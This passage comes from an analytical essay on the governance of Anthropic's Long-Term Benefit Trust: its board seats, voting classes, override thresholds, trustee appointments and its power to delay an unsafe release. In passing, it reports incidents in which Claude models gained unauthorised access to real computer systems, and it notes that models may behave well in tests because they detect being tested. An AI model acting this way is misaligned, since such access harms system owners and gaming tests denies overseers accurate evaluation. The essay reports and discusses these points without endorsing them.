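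The trust's power has weakened one of the usual checks on Anthropic's managers. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She now helps to look for board members who will supervise her, although the trustees choose their own directors.

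If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the founders' share 450 days after that, without paying for it. Five of the seven founders would probably have to leave for this to happen. If exactly three remained, two of them could direct most votes on general matters.

The trust can outlast the founders' share. Once that share is gone, according to KSL, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Directors with staggered terms usually can't be removed without cause, so the trustees' ability to dismiss a director quickly would then depend on whether the charter exempts Class T from that rule.

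### Counting the seven seats

On paper the trustees have four of the seven seats. When loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter then in force, one of the four was empty. Loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, counted these directors in early October 2026:

- Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders;
- Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred shares;
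- Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, elected by the trust.

The fourth trust director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. If the three remaining trust directors disagreed with the other three, the vote would be tied. Under that charter the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have decided a dispute between the trust's directors and the company's managers, despite the trust's formal majority.

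Loops's reading fits Anthropic's description of the trust's power. The filing gives the trustees a majority of the "authorized" directors, a number that counts seats whether or not they are filled. The trustees have a working majority only while all four seats are full.

The offering changed who elects the other three directors. The Class F share now carries 50.1% of the votes for each of them, so the preferred shareholders no longer have a seat of their own. The trustees can still elect four of the seven directors. If they have filled the empty seat, their directors can win four to three when they all agree. If the seat is still empty and the new charter keeps the tie-break, the chief executive still decides tied votes.

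The trustees can solve this problem by appointing someone, as loops urged them to do. The trust's majority may have another weakness. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees could not fill that seat freely, they would be sure of only three of the seven directors.

### A release the trustees think is unsafe

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in ten days, and the trustees come to believe that criminals could use it to shut down power grids. The trustees want at least three more months of testing, but the chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are good enough.

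The trustees might not learn of the release through their right to advance notice. According to loops, the events the old charter required notice of included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. When customers use Claude over the internet, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls, so an ordinary release is probably not a transfer. The distinction makes some sense, because the company can switch off a service but cannot easily take back a copy of a model. But criminals could do a lot of damage before the company switched the service off.

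The trustees have other sources of information. The board has a safety and risk committee, and in October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Either could warn the trustees, although a director's duty of confidentiality to the company may limit what they can pass on. By one account, the trustees also receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewer.

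The trustees can also use their right to information to ask for documents, such as the results of the company's tests on attacks against power grids, although the company can withhold some. They can question the directors they appointed, and those directors can question any manager. A right to interview the engineers is more useful than a right to documents, because the engineers may know which tests the company skipped.

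The trustees could urge their four directors to seek a delay. The directors must decide for themselves, but because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they may put public safety ahead of some profit. If all four agree, they can order the delay by four votes to three, but the proposal fails if one of them sides with the managers.

The trustees could then replace that director. Delaware law normally lets the only holder of a class of shares act by signing a document, without calling a meeting, so the legal step could take a day, but the search would probably take much longer. A good candidate would need to understand AI, have no serious conflicts of interest, and be willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies during a fight with its chief executive. The new director would also need time to study the evidence before voting. The Novo Nordisk Foundation took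 24 days to replace most of a board, even though it had candidates ready when it started.

An empty seat would weaken the trustees' position. Their three directors could propose a delay, but the chief executive could defeat it if the tie-break still applied. Even without a tie-break, a tied vote would probably not stop the release. Managers do not usually need a board vote for each new product, so the release would go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it.

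A united group of four could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but not as a director, because his board seat depends on a general vote in which he and the other founders hold 50.1%. He would therefore still be on the board when his successor took over, and the trustees would have no direct say in choosing that successor.

The trustees cannot stop the release themselves, because they have no veto over it and no authority to instruct engineers. Their power suits a disagreement that develops over months, such as one over a gradual decline in the quality of safety testing. It works poorly against a decision that managers can carry out in ten days, unless the current directors share the trustees' concern.

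Managers may still hold back a release because they know the trustees could change the board later. How much this matters depends on whether managers think the trustees would do it, and on whether the trustees would keep their powers if they tried.

### How the trust could lose its powers

The trust's security depends on two documents. The charter creates the Class T share and the rights attached to it, and anyone can get a copy from the state of Delaware. The trust agreement governs the trustees, and Anthropic had not published it by early October 2026. Even a very secure Class T share would be of little use if the trust agreement let someone else replace the trustees who hold it.

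Under the original override, the supermajority of stockholders needed to change the trust would rise as the trust gained more board seats, but Anthropic gave no figures in its 2023 account. The threshold usually reported is 85%, which would have let holders of just over 15% of the votes block a change.

The charter contained part of the trust's original protection. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman about copies he had obtained from Delaware, reported that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required both a shareholder vote above a set level, called the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and the support of at least 75% of the board. With five directors, four would have had to agree, so any two could have blocked a change. Stein-Perlman thought this would give the trust a lot of protection once it elected three of the five, but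 only against changes to the charter.

By October 2026 the charter contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. If shareholders could still end the trust without its consent, that power had to be in the trust agreement.

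The offering seems to have given the founders and employees a power of this kind. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", and that they will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave. The employees' Class E votes apply only to certain matters, presumably including the trust's powers. He adds that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An early employee who has pledged a large holding could therefore have far more influence than a recent recruit.

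"Overrule" could mean ending the trust's right to elect directors, which would threaten the trust's existence, or something narrower, such as reversing a particular appointment, which would mostly limit individual decisions. In either case, insiders would hold this power. Public investors could not use it on their own, and the trustees could not count on them for protection.

If the old 85% threshold had instead continued and now covered all general votes, the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would need another 34.9 points to end the trust. That is about 70% of the 49.9 points held by Class A shareholders, though the founders' own Class A shares would make it easier to reach. Other investors could muster at most 49.9%, so they could not end the trust without the founders. Even under the old rule, the founders' new share would have made them the people the trustees most needed to satisfy.

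KSL reports that Anthropic's filing also covers what would happen if the Class T share disappeared or passed to someone not bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but Anthropic created the trust because it thought those rules were not enough on their own.

### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust had real power. The shareholders could remove the trust's powers, and Anthropic had not said how many shareholders that would take. If the threshold was low, or if a few friendly investors held enough shares, the trustees could act only as long as the shareholders approved. He added that the shareholders might never need to remove the powers, because trustees who feared losing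 them would avoid a confrontation.

Morley and colleagues had defended the override the year before, calling it a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Their reasoning deserves some weight, because the trustees choose their own successors and have no money at risk, so someone needs to be able to act if they become foolish or corrupt. The Tata trusts show how much trouble divided trustees can cause, even at a company their trusts have controlled for generations.

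A more recent defence of letting a large majority of investors end Anthropic's trust draws on the history of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the American ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper co-written by the law professor Jesse Fried that warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which a mission's guardians harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. According to the paper, the investors' power to end the trust is an advantage over the structure of Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

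These arguments justify having an override, but Stein-Perlman's complaint was mainly that nobody could tell how easy it was to use. A threshold of 85% would make it a failsafe, but at 51% the trustees would be little more than advisers. After reading the charter, he thought all his concerns still applied in some form, though he considered it slightly good news that the charter contained nothing alarming.

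The 2026 filing counters part of his argument. The trustees have a formal right to a majority of the board, so they are not powerless. Outside investors are also now much less likely to strip them of that right, because the founders hold most of the general votes.

But the filing makes the trustees more dependent on the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, the chief executive, whom the trust's directors might want to dismiss, belongs to one of the two groups that can overrule the trust. He would have only one of the seven votes in that group, Founder LLC, and would need three colleagues to join him. The founders have worked together for many years, though, and would probably be reluctant to side with the trustees against him.

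The employees might be a better safeguard than the investors were. Many of them joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and those who have pledged most of their wealth to charity have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But staff can be very loyal to a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all its employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Anthropic's trustees could expect more support if they could show the staff strong evidence of danger. But much of that evidence would belong to the company, and the trustees might not be free to share it.

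The trust therefore has some power, but it is probably much stronger when the founders are divided than when they are united. Nobody could use the Class F share against the trustees if four founders agreed with them that a model was unsafe. But if all seven founders thought the trustees were wrong, the trustees would need employees to refuse to join the founders in opposing them.

Anthropic could settle much of this debate by publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Loops inferred from the charter that the trust had signed the voting agreement, which might require it to choose directors in a particular way, for example by accepting a candidate the founders had nominated. The trust agreement could also contain further rules on how the trustees choose or remove one another. Outsiders know how many board seats the trust fills, but without these documents they can't be certain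 that the trustees are free to choose the directors.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can enforce the trust, as can any group of stockholders that has held enough of the company's equity for long enough. They do not give the required percentage or period. An investor who bought shares in the November offering would presumably have to wait before joining such a group.

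Stein-Perlman worried that this power gave the company or its investors a simple way to "subvert the Trust". The fear is probably exaggerated if the power is an ordinary right of enforcement, which would not let them choose directors in the trustees' place. The trustees also have a lot of discretion, because their task is to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. A stockholder could argue that they had ignored profit, but a court would be unlikely to agree just because they had wanted three more months of testing. Even so, the threat of an expensive lawsuit could make a cautious trustee more hesitant to act.

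The more serious problem is that neither the company nor the stockholders who can enforce the trust have much reason to sue trustees who do too little. If the trustees left a seat empty for a year or never questioned an unsafe release, the company's managers would be unlikely to complain, and most investors would have no reason to. People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot enforce the trust unless they belong to a qualifying group of stockholders.

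The trustees would have a similar difficulty suing the directors. Under the Delaware Code, to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and the public interest, a stockholder must own at least 2% of its shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, an investor would need about 24,100 Class A shares. The trust's only share has no economic rights and no market price, so the trustees almost certainly could not bring such a case.

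## What Anthropic's trustees have done since 2023

Nobody has much reason to sue Anthropic's trustees for doing too little, so outsiders have to judge them by their public record, which is mostly appointments. By late October 2026 the trustees had elected four directors and chosen four new trustees, but they had left some seats empty for more than a year. Much less is public about the advice they give the company.

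### Nine trustees for five seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic introduced them in 2023 as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five have since left.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | Still serving |
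| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
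| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge and head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government. The trust has not had five members since. Fontaine took one of the two empty seats 18 months after Matheny left. In January 2026 two trustees left and only Cuéllar joined, which brought the number back to three.

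Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July, and Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth. But Cuéllar left within weeks. Stubbs joined on 21 October, but one seat was still open, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

Between Matheny's departure and Stubbs's arrival, the trust had only three members about two-thirds of the time. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could then choose most of Anthropic's board. A group of three also has fewer people to read safety reports, and the trustees have other demanding jobs, with Shah and Fontaine each running an organisation.

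The trustees may have left a seat empty to avoid a poor choice. That is a sensible reason to wait a few months but a weaker one to wait 18, especially since trustees serve one-year terms and they could soon have replaced a bad choice.

### Four directors, most of them late

The trust gained its board seats in stages. In December 2023 a company spokesperson said the trust could elect one of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In May 2024 press reports based on the company's charter said Anthropic had raised enough money to bring the second seat forward to July and the third to November.

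| Trust's seat | Available from | Director | Elected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2023 or earlier | Jay Kreps, a software executive | May 2024 | At least five months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Ten months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | When the board grew to seven | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Unknown |
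| First, after Kreps resigned | May 2026 | Nobody by early October | – | At least four months |

In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the trust did so in under three. But four years was the outer limit, and if the press reports are right, the trust could have had a majority in November 2024 and took another 17 months to get one. A careful search for a director can easily last six months, which would excuse the first delay but not the third.

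The size of the board may explain part of the delay. Once Hastings joined, two of the five directors were trust directors. The others were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. A third trust director could join only if one of those three left or the board grew. Anthropic enlarged the board to seven, so nobody lost a seat, but the trust now needed four directors for a majority instead of three.

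When Anthropic announced the appointments of Liddell and Narasimhan, it did not explain why the board was larger. The trustees may have wanted a larger board because it can do more work, or it may have been a compromise to spare the founders.

Because of the delays, the Amodeis and Razavi outnumbered the trust's directors from November 2024 until Liddell arrived, at first by three to one and then by three to two. In April 2026 the trust's directors became a majority of those serving, but Kreps resigned the next month, leaving the two sides level again.

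### Advice between appointments

Anthropic's announcements describe the trustees' other work in general terms. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said the trustees advise the board and senior managers on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, and when it announced Bernanke's appointment, it said they advise on "critical decisions". Anthropic did not say in either announcement how often the trustees meet, what they have recommended, or whether the managers followed their advice.

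Bernanke's role is slightly clearer. He will contribute to Anthropic's research on how AI affects the economy, as well as to its other work. This should bring him into regular contact with the company's researchers, who may tell him things that a formal report would leave out. But a trustee who helps with the company's research may become reluctant to criticise the company. The Danish foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied had the same difficulty when their directors became too close to the managers.

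The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling models that could be dangerous, required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. If managers decided that a new model did not need stronger safeguards, they had to share that decision and the report behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

That rule gave the trustees important information without their having to ask for it, but the policy did not let them refuse a change or reject a report's conclusions. If they disagreed, they could only argue their case or turn to the directors they had elected.

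The best evidence of the trustees' influence would be a decision that managers changed after hearing from them. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, is a possible example. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei listed the decision to delay Mythos among the costly things the company had done for safety.

Even if the trustees recommended limiting the release of Mythos, the managers might have limited it without their advice. To show that the trustees made a difference, Anthropic would need to produce an earlier plan for a wider or faster release and evidence that the trustees' advice changed it. Trustees who only endorse cautious decisions may still be useful, because they make it harder for managers to change their minds later, but they have not yet been tested by a disagreement with the managers.

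### The dropped pledge and the breaches

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the new version for dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control, even if its rivals kept going. Mowshowitz lists this among Calvin's complaints about the company.

Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the only trustees at the time. The old policy required the board to consult them before approving the new one, which gave them a formal opportunity to object. Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, all chosen by the trust, held three of the board's six occupied seats, enough to deny the new policy an ordinary majority.

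They may have thought the change was right. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, it could lose its influence over how the industry develops AI, and perhaps the money it needs for safety research. The company later said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Calvin also criticised. A trustee could accept the company's argument without neglecting the trust's purpose, but it is dangerous because a company can use it to justify almost any release.

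The second test came on 30 July, when Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In a letter to Congress, the company had said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. According to Calvin, the company later walked the letter back.

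The trustees needed to know whether that explanation was right. A misconfigured test is mainly a problem for the engineers who set it up, but a model that breaks into outside systems in pursuit of a goal could do so again in other circumstances, which might justify delaying a release. If the trustees heard only the managers' explanation, they had little basis for judging which it was. An outside review would help if they received its findings directly and could question the reviewers.

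Public silence from the trustees in either case would not show that they did nothing. A private objection can work better than a press release, because managers can give way without embarrassment. It can also fail without anyone outside hearing of it. The following would be better evidence of what the trustees did:

- a dated record of the consultation on the new policy, with the trustees' comments and any changes that followed;
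- the votes of the trust's directors when the board approved it;
- the date on which the trustees first learned of the breaches, and how they learned;
- any documents they requested, interviews they held or outside review they asked for.

A public statement would be weaker evidence than any of these, because trustees can express deep concern about a security breach without asking any engineers what happened.

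### A governance body without AI safety researchers

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's membership supports his view, since it has not included a specialist in technical AI safety since Christiano left in April 2024. Yet according to Financial Express, the company's revised prospectus still describes a trust of five people with expertise in areas that include AI safety.

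Anthropic replies that AI will affect much more than technology. It made this argument when announcing both Fontaine's and Cuéllar's appointments, pointing to global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Bernanke's experience managing a financial crisis may be useful if AI suddenly puts many people out of work.

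This is a good case for including a diplomat or an economist, but it doesn't explain why the trust has no AI safety researcher when it has an empty seat. In 2023 Anthropic gave two examples of what the trust was for: making sure that managers carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks, and that they protect the models from theft by hostile states. Fontaine's background is relevant to preventing theft, but none of the current trustees has specialised in evaluating models for catastrophic risks.

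Stubbs comes closest. He belonged to a team that found, against most physicists' expectations, that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also advises the American government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. With this background, he should be able to recognise a badly designed experiment, even if he has never run a safety test on an AI model. Kahn adds that Stubbs has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question.

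The trustees could make up for their own lack of expertise by choosing directors who have it, because the directors vote on the company's decisions. Instead, they have mostly chosen people who have run very large companies. Narasimhan's experience is probably the most relevant to safety. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows how a company must prove to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe.

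But a medicine is easier to test before approval. A drug company can give a pill to thousands of patients and count the side effects, whereas an AI model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Directors who are new to AI would need someone to explain that difference, and the board members best able to do so are Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the directors are supposed to supervise.

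The choice of experienced executives may reflect what happened at OpenAI. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could, but that the company cared a great deal about stability.

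Directors who have run large companies are less likely to dismiss a chief executive without planning what happens next. Hastings and Narasimhan may also be better able to stand up to him because they don't need the job. An AI safety researcher with no business experience could easily lose an argument with both of them. The trustees therefore had good reasons for each choice, but a board with four seats filled by the trust has room for at least one such researcher.

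### The company's part in choosing its supervisors

According to Anthropic's announcements, the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". When the company described the process in 2023, it mentioned only a vote of the trustees. Shah, the chair, is the only remaining trustee from the group that Anthropic's board selected. The company has therefore had a part in choosing almost everyone, and probably everyone, who has served on the trust.

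Fontaine's appointment gives some idea of what consultation can involve. He said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had convinced him that the company took the risks seriously. Candidates need to meet the managers to learn what they are joining, but these meetings also let the managers judge them, and the trustees may hesitate to appoint someone the chief executive plainly dislikes.

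Anthropic can reasonably reply that it has no veto and that the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. It may also know about conflicts of interest that the trustees would miss. The Guardian's editor has a similar role when the Scott Trust chooses its chair. The strongest sign of independence would be an appointment the managers had opposed, though the trustees might keep the disagreement private.

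Cuéllar left the trust after a little over six months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. Constantin (2026) reported the move on 4 August in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. His job as a trustee had included choosing directors to supervise her.

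He probably did not expect this when he joined the trust, because he then planned to return to Stanford in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. The company disclosed the three breaches on 30 July and announced his new job five days later. Companies rarely hire a senior executive in five days, so he was very likely discussing the job while he was still one of the four trustees responsible for the company's response.

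Anthropic announced that the trustee had stepped down and that the trust would choose a successor in the usual way. His departure avoids the obvious conflict of one person serving both the trust and the company, but before he left, a trustee hoping for a job might have avoided annoying his future employer. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether he withdrew from the trust's business during the job discussions.

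Even if Cuéllar behaved perfectly, his move shows other trustees that the company may offer them a senior job. Trustees with no shares are supposed to have no financial interest in pleasing the managers, but the prospect of an executive's salary gives them one. The trust could forbid its members to work for Anthropic until two years after they leave. The company would occasionally lose a good recruit, but removing the temptation seems worth it.

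### What the trustees could publish

Critics also complain that outsiders can see very little of how the trust works. The Effective Altruism Forum's *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one critique, which says that the trust and the board are weak, influenced by investors and opaque, and that at least one of the trust's directors has shown no concern about the risk of human extinction. The complaint about opacity has the most support, since even the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026.

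The charge that investors influence the trust is weaker. The trustees have no shares, and the four directors they chose were not investors' nominees. The company's managers had much more opportunity to influence the trustees, because they were consulted on new trustees and controlled most of the information the trustees received.

Departures illustrate the problem with disclosure. In January 2026 Anthropic announced only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both praised the company's commitment to safety as they left, and they may have been ready to stop after more than two years. But trustees who lost their seats for asking too many questions might have left with much the same announcement, since departing trustees usually have little to gain from a public quarrel.

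In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Outsiders can learn little about this from the trustees' appointments, because the company gives up almost nothing when they elect a respected executive. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which the trustees wanted something expensive, such as three more months of testing, and the managers did not.

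The company has legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and news of a dispute between the trustees and the chief executive could alarm investors. Trustees may also speak more freely if they know nobody will publish their words.

A short annual statement would avoid most of these problems. The trustees could report how many times they met and who attended, as the Scott Trust has done for its own board. They could also state how often the company refused them information, whether the board consulted them before each change to its safety policy, and why any seat had been empty for more than six months. They could publish their advice two years later, when a dispute over a model would matter much less to investors and the model's weaknesses would be less useful to criminals.
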